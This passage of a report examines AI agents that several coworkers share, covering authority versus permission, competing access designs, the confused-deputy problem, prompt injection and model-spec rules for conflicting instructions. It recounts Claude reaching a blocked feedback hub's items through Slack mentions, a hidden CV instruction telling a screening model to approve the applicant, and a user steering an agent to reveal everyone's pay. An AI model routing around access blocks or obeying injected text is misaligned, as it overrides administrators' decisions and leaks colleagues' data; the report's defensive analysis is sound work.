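# Several people controlling one AI agent: conflicting instructions, shared responsibility and records of authority

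## What does it mean for several people to control one AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving a robot. Until recently, nearly every agent worked for one person, who typed a request and judged the result. Since about 2025, software companies have sold agents that a whole team shares, so one agent may get conflicting orders from a salesperson and an engineer. Employees with several managers have always had this problem, but an agent makes it worse because it can act on an order within minutes, before anyone who disagrees has read it.

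### Principals, authority and permission

An AI agent's principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. Writers on AI borrowed the term from economics and law, where it means a person for whom someone else acts. An instruction is a message in which a principal tells the agent to do or not do something, either once or as a standing rule. A shared agent takes instructions from two or more principals.

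Many people deal with an agent without being its principals. Suppose a manager asks an agent to collect holiday dates from six colleagues. The colleagues answer its messages, but the agent works only for the manager, and their answers are just facts it needs for the task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and points out that most earlier research on agents with several users dealt with cases like the manager's.

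They also put the difference into mathematics. An agent with one principal chooses, from the actions open to it, the action *a* with the highest value *u(a)* for that person. With *n* principals there are *n* such value functions, one per person, each covering how well the task goes for that person, whether their private information stays private, and whether they get what they prefer. The agent then has to find the action that maximises

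w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), where *a* must belong to a set F of allowed actions.

Each weight *w* sets how much one person's wishes count. F is the set of actions that the hard limits allow. An action falls outside F if it serves a junior person's request over a senior person's conflicting one, or if it reveals private information to someone the policy does not authorise to see it. The difficult part is choosing the weights and writing the rules that define F, which people have to do before the agent starts work.

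Such rules deal with both authority and permission, which are easy to confuse. Authority is a person's right to decide a given matter for the agent. Permission is what a computer system technically lets a person or an agent read or do. A payroll clerk whose login lets her raise her own salary in the database has permission to do so but not authority. The finance director who decides everyone's salary has that authority, even without a login to the database.

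An agent can also lack permission when the person instructing it has every right to ask. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a case involving Steph Soderborg, who works in product strategy and operations at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Soderborg asked Claude to find every sales representative who had requested an upcoming feature for a customer. The company's product-feedback hub blocked Claude's access, so Claude found the hub's items through mentions in Slack, the workplace chat platform. In about 26 minutes, it produced a list covering roughly 24 accounts. Todorova presents this as a success, and it may well have been. But the block alone didn't show whether someone at Anthropic had decided to keep Claude out of the hub or had just never connected it. The workaround is plainly harmless only if the hub had never been connected.

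Yang and colleagues separate the two ideas in their tests by giving each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10 and each sensitive resource a list of the people who may see it. *Harness-MU* (2026), which proposes a layer of control software around shared agents, takes a similar approach. Its list of authorised people for each sensitive item stays fixed whatever anyone tells the agent, so a user can't gain access by speaking as if they were in charge.

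Both works, though, rank users on a single scale of authority. In *Harness-MU*, the core goals of the highest-ranked active user become limits that the agent must respect for everyone. A single ranking suits an army better than an office, where a person's authority can depend on the matter. A company lawyer may decide what an advertisement can claim but have no say over when the product ships, so one number from 1 to 10 could not describe her authority over both. The definition above therefore ties authority to a given matter.

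### Four ways to share an agent

The simplest arrangement is for people to take turns with one agent in a shared workspace. Anthropic staff do this in Slack, where a colleague can pick up a conversation with Claude where the last person left off. Turn-taking needs no rules as long as everyone wants roughly the same thing. When they don't, a later message can undo an earlier one, and whoever sent the earlier one may find out only from the result.

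In other cases the people sharing an agent have authority over different matters. Anthropic's marketers post their drafts in a Slack channel, where Claude checks them against rules set by Molly Villagra, a lawyer at the company. Todorova reports that Claude works through the problems with the marketer who posted the draft and calls in a lawyer for whatever still needs legal sign-off. The marketers choose which drafts to submit, but the lawyers decide what can be published, and the arrangement works because everyone knows who decides what. Villagra can also change the rules by writing in the channel, as she did when she told Claude to verify its own factual queries before raising them. Every Friday Claude reviews the lawyers' feedback from that week and proposes an update to the shared instructions, which takes effect if Villagra approves it.

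People can also steer an agent at the same time. In 2000 the roboticist Ken Goldberg and colleagues put a robot arm online that moved a Ouija pointer around a board according to the combined mouse movements of many web visitors. The arm had almost no AI, but it is a simple example of simultaneous control. Chat agents rarely face this problem because typed messages arrive in some order and can wait in a queue, whereas an arm that two people push in different directions has to respond to both immediately. Spoken meetings fall between these cases, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Meetings, a product that adds Claude to a video call.

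Finally, a group can control an agent by voting. Botto, an image-making AI system that started in 2021, shows its pictures to an online community, which votes each week on which one to auction. No single member can instruct the system. The group as a whole is the principal, and what it wants depends partly on the method used to count the votes.

A real team may mix these. The legal review channel at Anthropic has divided authority, and within it the marketers also take turns.

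### Shared agents in ordinary use

Shared agents are already an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the best-documented one on 23 June. Claude Tag puts one Claude in each Slack channel a company chooses, and anyone in the channel can give it work by writing "@Claude". It breaks the task into stages, works through them with the tools administrators have connected for that channel, and posts the result in the thread, where everyone can see it. It remembers what happens in its channels and can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. If the company switches on what Anthropic calls ambient behaviour, it also follows up unprompted on threads that have gone quiet. An instruction may therefore still affect its work long after the person who gave it has left the conversation.

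Claude Tag differs in design from Anthropic's earlier agents, Claude Code and Cowork. Cat Wu, who heads product for those two, told Fortune (2026) that they were "very single-player", whereas in a channel everyone can "jump in, engage, and steer". Anthropic's previous Slack app, which Claude Tag was due to replace from 3 August 2026, was between the two designs. According to Slack's help page, members could mention Claude in a shared channel after each had connected their own Claude account.

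Anthropic says its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack’s newest team member* quotes a video in which Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team says instead that Claude Tag opens 65% of the requests to merge new code. The two measures can differ because a merge request may contain anywhere from a few lines to thousands. Both figures come from the company that sells the product, and neither measures how often two people direct the same piece of work.

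Todorova's examples suggest that several people control one agent less often than the word "multiplayer" implies. She describes the workflows of three employees, and in two of them a single person gives all the instructions. One of these began in a Slack thread of more than 15 messages, in which several people made suggestions and disagreed somewhat about what they needed. Hema Thanki, a product marketer, settled this by telling Claude to write the one-page document that the original requester had asked for, so Claude didn't have to choose between the colleagues.

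Other companies sell similar products, and Microsoft's came earlier. In *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Herskowitz (2025) announced a public preview in October 2025 that lets every member of a group chat prompt the same Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In her example, colleagues from sales, engineering and finance each ask Copilot for their own part of one strategy document. They divide the work and never contradict each other, as is usually the case in vendors' examples. Microsoft (2026) has since told administrators about new functions for Channel Agent, an agent that belongs to a channel in Teams, Microsoft's chat product.

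OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) followed in April, announcing agents that a team builds once and then uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. Anyone on OpenAI's accounting team can use one that prepares parts of the month-end accounts. The product began as a research preview and is now generally available to business and education customers. The company went further at its developer conference on 29 September. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents ChatGPT as a surface that people and agents share. Engadget's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* reports that staff at client companies will be able to call on ChatGPT by name in Slack and Teams channels, as they already can with Claude.

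*Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Salesforce, which owns Slack, launched Slack Code on 20 August with four coding agents from other companies: Claude Code, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot and Vercel's agent. Each can work in a dedicated channel where a team can watch and redirect it. Slack has since opened the system to any developer, after more than 150 customers and partners asked to bring their own agents. Slack also says that GitHub Copilot opens such a channel in 30% of its agent sessions. This is some evidence of demand, although only one person in a channel may be giving the agent instructions.

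Yang and colleagues explain that the language models inside these products are normally trained on conversations with one user. Each conversation has a place for the developer's background text, the user's messages and the model's replies. When four coworkers share an agent, the software around the model typically puts all their messages in the user's place with each sender's name in front, so only these labels distinguish one coworker from another. Training also tends to reduce preferences to a single score for each answer, which does not show who gained and who lost by it.

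### Ana, Ben and Chloe

At an invented software company, Ana leads engineering, Ben is an engineer on her team, and Chloe is the product manager. All three share an agent in a chat channel, and it can change the product's code and release new versions to customers. On Wednesday afternoon Ben tells it to release a fix that night. An hour later Chloe tells it to change nothing before she demonstrates the product to a customer on Thursday. Ana has not written anything.

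The agent can do a fair amount that neither of them objects to, such as preparing the fix and testing it on a separate copy of the product. After that, anything it does will go against what one of them wants. This includes waiting, because if the agent asks for guidance and nobody answers until Thursday afternoon, Chloe gets her way.

Rank can sometimes settle which instruction counts. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer asks to carry on and to post updates on a personal blog. The chief executive outranks the engineer, so the halt stands. Rank doesn't help with Ben and Chloe, because neither is the other's boss. Following the first message would favour Ben and following the last would favour Chloe, but the order of the messages has nothing to do with who is right. Asking who is responsible for the matter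 looks more promising, but the release is both a repair, which sounds like engineering's business, and a change to what a customer will see on Thursday, which sounds like Chloe's. Permissions don't settle it either, since both of them can write to the agent and the agent is able to release. Ana could decide between them if releases are hers to decide, but whether her decision binds Chloe, who does not report to her, depends on the company.

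People may also disagree about who is responsible for the result. If the agent releases the fix and the demonstration fails, Chloe will blame Ben. Ben may reply that the agent had her message and went ahead anyway, and both may wonder why whoever set up the agent let it release software without asking Ana. If the agent holds the fix back and customers lose data overnight, they will have the same argument with Ben blaming Chloe.

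Whoever tries to settle that argument on Friday will want a record of who decided. The channel still holds both messages. Claude Tag, for example, also gives administrators a log of everything Claude has done and who requested each task. Such a log would list Ben's name beside the release. Chloe's name might not appear at all, because an order to change nothing produces no action to log. The log also would not show whether anyone had told the agent that Chloe decides what happens the night before a demonstration.

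## Whose permissions does a shared agent use?

When only one person uses an agent, it can use her permissions and read whatever she can read. This works because the same person asks the question, provides the login and reads the answer. In a shared channel, these can be three different people. Ben might ask a question while the agent is still logged in as Ana, and Chloe might read the reply.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), a post by Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team, gives two reasons why a shared agent can't simply act as its user. When three engineers and a product manager debug a fault together, no single person's permissions are right throughout. Agents also keep working after the person who asked has logged off. Suppose Ana asks the agent to write a report every Friday and then leaves the company. The report stops if the company closes her account, but if it forgets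 to, the agent keeps reading files with a former employee's permissions.

Software companies have proposed three designs. With requester's access, the agent uses the permissions of whoever made the current request. With the agent's own access, it has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what those accounts can access. With what this report calls common access, the agent can read only material that everyone who will see the answer is allowed to read.

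### One question about salaries

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a channel with an agent. All three are allowed to read the company's code, but only Ana can read salaries and only Chloe can read customer records. In the channel, Ana asks the agent what each engineer on her team earns.

If the agent uses the requester's access, it answers Ana's question by opening the salary table with her permissions and posting the figures in the channel. Ben can read them there, even though he can't open the table and the agent would have failed if he had asked.

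If the agent uses its own access, Ana's permissions make no difference. When the administrator has connected it only to the code, Ana gets no answer, even though she is entitled to one. When the administrator has also connected it to the salary table, Ana gets her answer, but Ben reads it too, and he could have asked for the figures himself.

With common access, the software works out what the three people's permissions have in common before the agent looks anything up:

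{code, salaries} ∩ {code} ∩ {code, customer records} = {code}

The agent therefore can't read the salaries, and Ben doesn't learn them. Ana has to ask again in a private conversation with the agent, where it can use everything she is allowed to see.

| Design | Agent can read when Ana asks | When Ben asks | When Chloe asks | What Ben learns when Ana asks about salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's access | code, salaries | code | code, customer records | the salaries, from the reply |
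| Agent's own access, code connected | code | code | code | nothing |
| Agent's own access, everything connected | code, salaries, customer records | the same | the same | the salaries, and he could have asked himself |
| Common access | code | code | code | nothing |

A cautious administrator can thus get the same result as common access by connecting only the code, as long as the channel's membership doesn't change. If a contractor who may not read the code joins, an agent using common access immediately loses all access, whereas one using the administrator's setting can still read the code until someone changes the setting.

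### Requester's access

PromptQL, a company that sells shared agents it calls bots, uses the requester's access and argues for this over Anthropic's approach. According to *User-authorized Multiplayer AI*, the company's account of its own product, a bot has no logins of its own. When Ana asks it something, the software gathers only the background documents she may see and runs every database query as her. When Ben asks next, it switches to his permissions. The employer already keeps these permissions for each employee, so nobody has to maintain a second set for the bot. An employee who changes jobs also loses access through the bot automatically.

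PromptQL addresses the problem of unattended work by noting that somebody always scheduled it. The software can use that person's identity for each run, which keeps a name attached to the result but also makes the work depend on that person. If Ana loses her right to see salaries, her Friday report loses the salary figures, and if she leaves, a colleague has to take over the report.

PromptQL claims that its design leaves "no path for one person to reach data they otherwise couldn't". But its user guide, *Bots*, states that everyone who can see a bot can read its replies, even people who couldn't open the original source. So the claim is true only of Ben's own requests, because he can also read the bot's replies to Ana. PromptQL advises people to do sensitive work with a private bot and have it send the shared bot only the results they choose. That would protect the salaries as long as Ana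 remembers who else is in the channel.

Under the rules in *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, from the workplace chat company Mattermost, only Ana can approve a lookup she requested, and it normally runs with her login. Once the result comes back, the software prompts her to share it with the channel or keep it private. Until she shares it, Ben can see which tool ran but not what she asked the tool for. Earlier versions showed those details to the whole channel before she had approved the lookup.

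These steps take time. If Ana closes her laptop without approving, the request waits indefinitely, because no colleague or administrator can approve it for her. An administrator can exempt a tool from both steps, but its results then go straight to the channel. When an automated message triggers the agent, it can use only exempt tools. Mattermost has therefore largely given up unattended work to keep a person in charge of each lookup.

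### The agent's own access in Claude Tag

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Tag. In a channel, Claude has its own account in each system it uses. For example, it posts in Slack as the Claude app and queries the company's database through an account that an administrator created for it. The administrator sets a default level of access that every channel in the workspace inherits, and can then change it for particular channels. An engineering channel might get access to the code, and one private channel might get access to the customer records. Claude's access to the same database can also vary by channel. For example, it might have permission to read the database in a general channel and to change it in the data team's private channel.

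Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity for all the public ones. What Claude learns in a private channel stays there, and revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used. Administrators also choose the standing instructions for each channel and, on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which employees may use Claude.

In one-to-one direct messages, however, Claude uses the person's own Claude account and logins, which is requester's access. Anthropic recommends direct messages for tasks such as drafting email. Ana could safely ask about salaries there, since nobody else reads the reply.

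Anthropic accepts the main consequence of its design for channels, which is that a member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. Zweben calls this an unusual but necessary step for agents that work on their own and for several people. He also writes that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents", because no personal logins are involved. That was a fair description of Ana's private drafts in June, but a salary table belongs to the company, and Ben can read it through Claude if an administrator connects it to the channel.

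Whoever sets up the channel then decides what Ben may read, rather than whoever manages the salary table. Anyone who can invite new members also has some control over this, but may not know what Claude can open there. PromptQL objects to this because channel membership lets someone take part in a conversation but shouldn't determine what they may read.

The objection is weaker if administrators choose carefully. Zweben says they can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has, which for Ana, Ben and Chloe is only the code. But his advice on how much to grant is inconsistent. He observes that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later, but he recommends starting with a baseline in a few channels and adding access "one deliberate grant at a time".

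A careless setup can give users far more access than anyone intended. Tenable, a security company, found that some connections can use the login of the administrator who set them up. Anthropic tells administrators to always connect a dedicated account, never their own, because every member of the channel can use whatever the connected account can access.

Claude Tag can now use some of a requester's own access in channels. As late as July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* limited personal connectors, the tools people have linked to their own Claude accounts, to direct messages. *Claude Tag*, a page on a personal notes site, dates the change to 24 September 2026. If Ana asks in a channel for a free slot in her calendar, Claude shows her a prompt that only she can see. She can refuse access, allow it, or allow it but review each result before it appears. Ben's requests and scheduled work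 never use her connectors.

If Ana simply allows it, software screens each result for sensitive material before posting. Pay records count as sensitive, so the screen might well catch the answer to her salary question. But Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and the screen doesn't check whether the other people in the channel have the same access as the person who asked. Anthropic still states in its documentation that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked", but since September that has been true only of the connections an administrator sets up for the channel.

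In June Anthropic announced plans for another check for organisations with complicated clearance rules. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. This would stop Claude from answering Ben if he asked for salaries in a channel connected to the salary table. He could still read Claude's reply to Ana, because the check would apply only to the person who asks.

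### Common access

Kolhe (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that a shared agent's permissions should depend on who will read its output. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions and stands to gain if others accept the argument.

Kolhe's example comes from a paper by the OpenID Foundation, an organisation that develops standards for logging in. A chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a Slack channel, and the agent uses the CFO's login. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget. The agent opens the executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to see, and the whole channel learns what the chief executive earns. Requester's access would have prevented this leak, because the agent would have used the analyst's permissions. But if the CFO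 had asked the same question in the same channel, the analyst would still have seen the answer.

Kolhe proposes that the software identify everyone who will see the reply, work out what all of them may read, and give the agent a key limited to that material. The agent would never receive the chief executive's salary, so the software would not have to filter it out of the reply. The method depends on accurate records, since an out-of-date list of who may read what would give the agent the wrong access.

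Even with perfect records, the restriction would be severe in a large channel, where the least trusted member sets the limit for everyone. Adding one intern could stop the agent from answering questions it answered the day before. People who join later can also usually read earlier messages, so a reply that was safe when the agent posted it may not be safe once they join. To prevent that, the software would have to hide old replies from newcomers or guess who might join.

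Claude Tag applies a version of this rule to visitors from outside the company. By default, Claude doesn't work in a channel that includes a Slack guest. An administrator can allow it, but Anthropic still prevents Claude from searching the workspace or reading other channels while a guest is present, because the results could include things the guest can't see. For the same reason, Claude never searches private channels. Anthropic doesn't extend the rule to databases an administrator connects. In a channel with only employees, Claude can post what it finds in those databases without checking whether each person in the channel could have opened it.

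### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its powers for the wrong person. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were also in that directory.

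Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote its notes over the company's bills.

Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had powers from both the user and the company and no way to keep them apart. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much. The compiler could not refuse every file in its own directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. The engineers then let the compiler declare whose power it was using for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of power. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give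 the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user would not have had.

An agent with its own access is in much the same position as the compiler. It can read the salary table, Ben can't, and Ben can ask it to. Whether this counts as confusion depends on what the administrator wanted. The agent is working as intended if she connected the table for everyone in the channel. But if she connected it for Ana and forgot that Ben was a member, he has used the agent's access in a way she never approved. The software can't distinguish these cases because the connection is the same in both.

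Using the requester's access removes this simple form of the problem, since the agent adds no permissions of its own to Ben's request. The drawback, which Mattermost and PromptQL's customers also face, is that work stops or changes hands when a particular person is away. A harder form of the problem remains, because while the agent is working with Ana's permissions, Ben can write in the same thread that it should list everyone's pay as well. Mattermost doesn't let onlookers approve lookups because the lookup would run with Ana's login at someone else's request. Anthropic has designed Claude to treat other people's messages during Ana's task as information and to take instructions only from her.

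For reading, common access also covers this harder form. The agent can't open anything that Ben couldn't open himself, however cleverly he steers it. The drawback is that Ana can't have the agent use the salary table while Ben is in the channel.

### Limits outside the model

An administrator might try to avoid all this by connecting the salary table and adding an instruction for the agent to discuss salaries only with Ana. When the agent reads the table, the figures become part of the language model's input text. The instruction is also just part of that text, and nothing else keeps the figures from Ben.

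In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains why this is weak protection. A language model predicts the next text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from material to be read. If a company uses a model to sort job applications, a candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve them for an interview, and the model may comply. This is called prompt injection.

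Databases had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it completely by sending user input in a way that the database never treats as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix and calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". The recommended defence is to use ordinary software, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement, to limit what the system can do. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Yang and colleagues, among others, have tested how well models keep one user's information from another.

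When the database enforces the limit, it refuses to return salaries to a query that arrives with Ben's permissions, however he words his request. PromptQL says it enforces permissions at this level. In Claude Tag, the logins that an administrator provides stay outside the isolated environment where Claude works. According to Anthropic, most requests to outside systems go through a separate program called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the administrator's rules and attaches a login if one applies. A message might trick Claude into trying a forbidden address, but the proxy would still block the request.

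If the rules behind such a barrier let the channel use the salary table, the proxy passes Ben's request as well as Ana's. It also can't control what Claude writes in the channel once the figures have arrived. Enforcing the rule about discussing salaries only with Ana would require either a separate connection for her or a check on who reads the replies.

David C favours a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. If the agent read a message from Ben during Ana's task, it would lose access to the salaries. If it read an email from a stranger, it would lose almost all its access. That would protect Ana from both of them, but in a busy channel, where the agent reads everyone's messages, it would have about as little access as it does under common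 access.

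## What is an agent told to do when its users disagree?

An agent that can release software could obey either Ben or Chloe, so it needs a way to choose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, including rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. Both companies use these documents in training, but the documents describe a goal that the models may not fully meet. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

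### Ranking the layers

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. The 27 October 2025 edition of its Model Spec lists five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules are the highest. They are mostly prohibitions, come only from the Model Spec, and cannot be overridden by anyone. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary, for instance with the user's age. Developer instructions are third and come from the customers who build products on OpenAI's models. User instructions are fourth. Guidelines are last, and an instruction can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Text that the model finds on a web page has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some.

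The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

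Anthropic recognises three main kinds of principal: itself, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. In the chapter *Understanding Principals*, it gives itself the highest authority. Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution*, dated 21 January 2026, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, so Anthropic's guidance for a product such as Claude Tag ought to agree with it.

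| Layer | OpenAI's name for it | Anthropic's name for it | At Ben and Chloe's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the model | root and system | Anthropic | the model's maker |
| The business that deploys it | developer | operator | whoever writes the agent's standing instructions |
| The people who give it work | user | user | Ana, Ben and Chloe |

These ranks depend on a person's role, not their job title. A chief executive who types into the chat is a user, and an intern who writes the product's background instructions speaks for the developer.

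### Two users at the same level

Ranking the layers works because each layer has a different job. The model's maker sets limits for millions of people, a business tightens them for one product, and a user makes specific requests. Software can also tell the layers apart by where their text arrives. But Ben and Chloe are both in the user layer, and their employer's higher rank doesn't determine which of them decides about Wednesday's release.

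OpenAI does have a rule for conflicts within a layer. Under the 2025 text, a later message at the same level supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, and thezvi reports that this still holds in the current edition. If *ℓ(m)* is the level of a message and *t(m)* is the time it arrived, message *m* overrides a conflicting message *m′* when

ℓ(m) > ℓ(m′), or ℓ(m) = ℓ(m′) and t(m) > t(m′).

This rule does not mention the sender's name, and the message format that OpenAI described in 2025 has a field for the sender's role but none for which user wrote the message. Read literally, the rule means that the agent follows whoever spoke last. Chloe wrote an hour after Ben, so the agent holds the release. If Ben repeats his order at six o'clock, the agent releases the fix. But when an agent acts at once, the first speaker has the advantage, because the agent carries out the instruction before anyone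 can object.

The rule makes much more sense when one person changes her mind, since her later message is the best evidence of what she wants now. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's own example of this, in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate dessert. ChatGPT should ask whether he means it and place the order if he confirms. It should not ask if he wants cupcakes for his child's class. The question works because he gave both instructions and knows which one he now prefers. If an agent asks Chloe whether she really wants to override Ben, she will say yes, but her answer won't explain why Ben wanted the fix.

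OpenAI also wants its models to work out what people intend, and to use judgement when that is only partly clear. A model that did this well would notice the two names and probably ask a question instead of treating Chloe's message as Ben's change of mind. The Model Spec therefore supports both responses, but asking, which follows from its general guidance on intent, is the better one.

Anthropic's constitution covers multiple users more directly. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users and what authority each has. One user may then direct a project's design while another allocates its resources, much as in a large organisation. A business can therefore divide authority by subject, but this does not help Ben and Chloe, because their employer has not done so.

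A business can probably get the same result from OpenAI's models, because developers outrank users. If the developer's instructions make Ana responsible for releases, an order from Ben that contradicts hers also conflicts with those instructions, so its timing no longer matters. This depends on where the software puts the company's instructions. If the software sends an administrator's rule to the model as a user message, the next person to write can override it.

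The same arrangement would let a group hold itself to a decision. thezvi complains that a user can't make his own ban on ordering dessert firm enough, because his later message always overrides it. A team that wants a release freeze to hold even if Ben later asks to lift it can ask the administrator to set it one layer above user messages, where Ben can't lift it alone.

### What the agent could do about Ben and Chloe

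Obeying the latest message is right when its author has read the earlier one and has the authority to change it. If Ana had written that she had spoken to Ben and the release should wait until Friday, the agent would be right to wait. But Chloe may not have scrolled up far enough to see Ben's order. Always obeying the latest message also gives an advantage to whoever watches the channel most closely.

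The agent could instead obey the more senior person. This is quick, and it is right when that person's seniority covers the matter in dispute. But it doesn't help when the users are equals, like Ben and Chloe, and the senior person may also know less. For example, a director might order a release without having heard that it failed its tests.

Besides preparing and testing the fix, the agent might find a plan that serves both purposes, such as releasing the fix to customers while Chloe gives her demonstration on a copy of the old version. This would break the letter of her order to change nothing, but it might give her everything she wanted from it. It could also ruin her plans if she meant to show the customer his own live account. OpenAI's current Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what people really want undermines their control. The agent should therefore propose the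 plan and wait for Chloe to agree. If she refuses, preparing and testing the fix, which both users accept, may not be enough, because the fix won't protect anyone's data until it is released.

Another option is to take only steps that the agent can reverse. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that agents should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This approach suits a release if the team can restore the old version within a minute and someone is watching for faults. But restoring the old version doesn't undo what happened while the new one ran, and Chloe's customer will remember if the fix breaks the product in front of him.

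In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly set this principle aside. thezvi reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the move changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. That may be true for one user, but in a shared channel Ben could tell the agent not to worry about side effects that would fall on Chloe, and someone has to decide whether his permission is enough.

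The agent's best first step is often to ask both users, because each may lack a fact that the other has. Ben may not know about the demonstration, and Chloe may not know that customers could lose data overnight. The agent should ask in the shared thread, where both can see the question and each other's answers. They could reply with an agreed scope, which OpenAI already wants agents to settle with a user before long tasks. In an example that Clubic describes, ChatGPT proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours before it books a business trip to London, and it must not exceed them even if doing so would help the traveller. Ben and Chloe might agree that the agent may release the fix if it passes its tests by nine that evening, and must restore the old version if anything looks wrong by eight the next morning.

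Asking the users to resolve a disagreement fails when nobody replies or when both users repeat their instructions. If an agent asks about every small difference, people will also learn to ignore its questions.

If they still disagree, the agent can escalate to Ana, provided that she has authority over releases and can answer that night. The agent should send her both original messages with its question so that she doesn't have to rely on its summary of the dispute. But Ana may be asleep, and Chloe may doubt that she is neutral because she is Ben's manager. The company can avoid much of this by naming the person who decides, and a deputy for evenings, before any dispute arises.

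Finally, the agent can wait. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That makes sense for root-level principles because most of them are prohibitions, which doing nothing rarely breaks. Chloe's order is also a prohibition, but Ben's isn't, so waiting obeys her and disobeys him. An agent that waits whenever its users disagree gives everyone in the channel a veto over every change. Waiting is right when delay would do less harm than a mistake, for instance if the fix only corrects a misspelt menu and the demonstration could win a large contract. It is a bad choice if customers are losing data, even though it may look cautious.

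In Ben and Chloe's case, a sensible agent would prepare the fix, post one question and one proposal in the thread, and refer the matter to Ana if they had not agreed by a stated hour. If Ana didn't answer either, the agent would still have to either release the fix or hold it. The company can choose that default in advance. For example, it could have the agent hold releases before a demonstration unless customers are losing data.

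### Seniority and authority by subject

A company could avoid most of this work by giving the agent its organisation chart and telling it to obey whoever ranks higher. One objection is that this would give senior staff more power than they already have. A junior engineer who thinks a director is wrong can ask for reasons or argue, and the director usually needs her to do the work, but an agent would do it without her. The rule would also apply rank where nobody meant to use it, so a director's passing remark about the colour of a button could overrule the designer who had spent a week on it.

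A company can assign authority by subject, as Anthropic does with its lawyers and marketers. At Ben and Chloe's company, engineering might decide about faults that lose data, while product decides about anything a customer will see in the day before a demonstration. Wednesday's release could fall under both rules, so the company also needs to say which takes priority. If the work doesn't divide naturally by subject, a team might prefer to vote or to weight each person's wishes.

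People also need a way to challenge these assignments. Ben might be able to dispute a decision in the thread and have someone other than Chloe review it. The agent would pause during the review only if pausing did little harm, because otherwise any challenge would work as a veto. The company could change the assignment if the same dispute kept coming up.

This answers only part of the objection. Managers will usually write the list of subjects, so they can give themselves whatever they would have won by rank. A written list at least lets Ben see why he lost and argue for a different rule, particularly if it includes reasons. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi advises operators to explain why they restrict Claude. If the company explains that it freezes releases because a customer once watched a demonstration crash, Ben can point out that his fix affects a part of the product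 that Chloe won't be showing.

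## How well do today's models handle conflicting instructions?

A written rule about who makes which decisions helps Chloe only if the model follows it when Ben argues. Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks, to test whether models do this. The first version appeared in April 2026, and a later revision added newer models. It now covers 26 models, 16 commercial and 10 open-weight (anyone can download and run these).

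Software generates the simulated employees, giving each a job, a temperament, an attitude to security and an authority level based on rank. Chief executives have a level of 9 or 10, managers 6, senior engineers 4 and interns 1. The agent has to choose between their orders, keep restricted data from some of them, and arrange meetings for them.

### Choosing whose orders to accept

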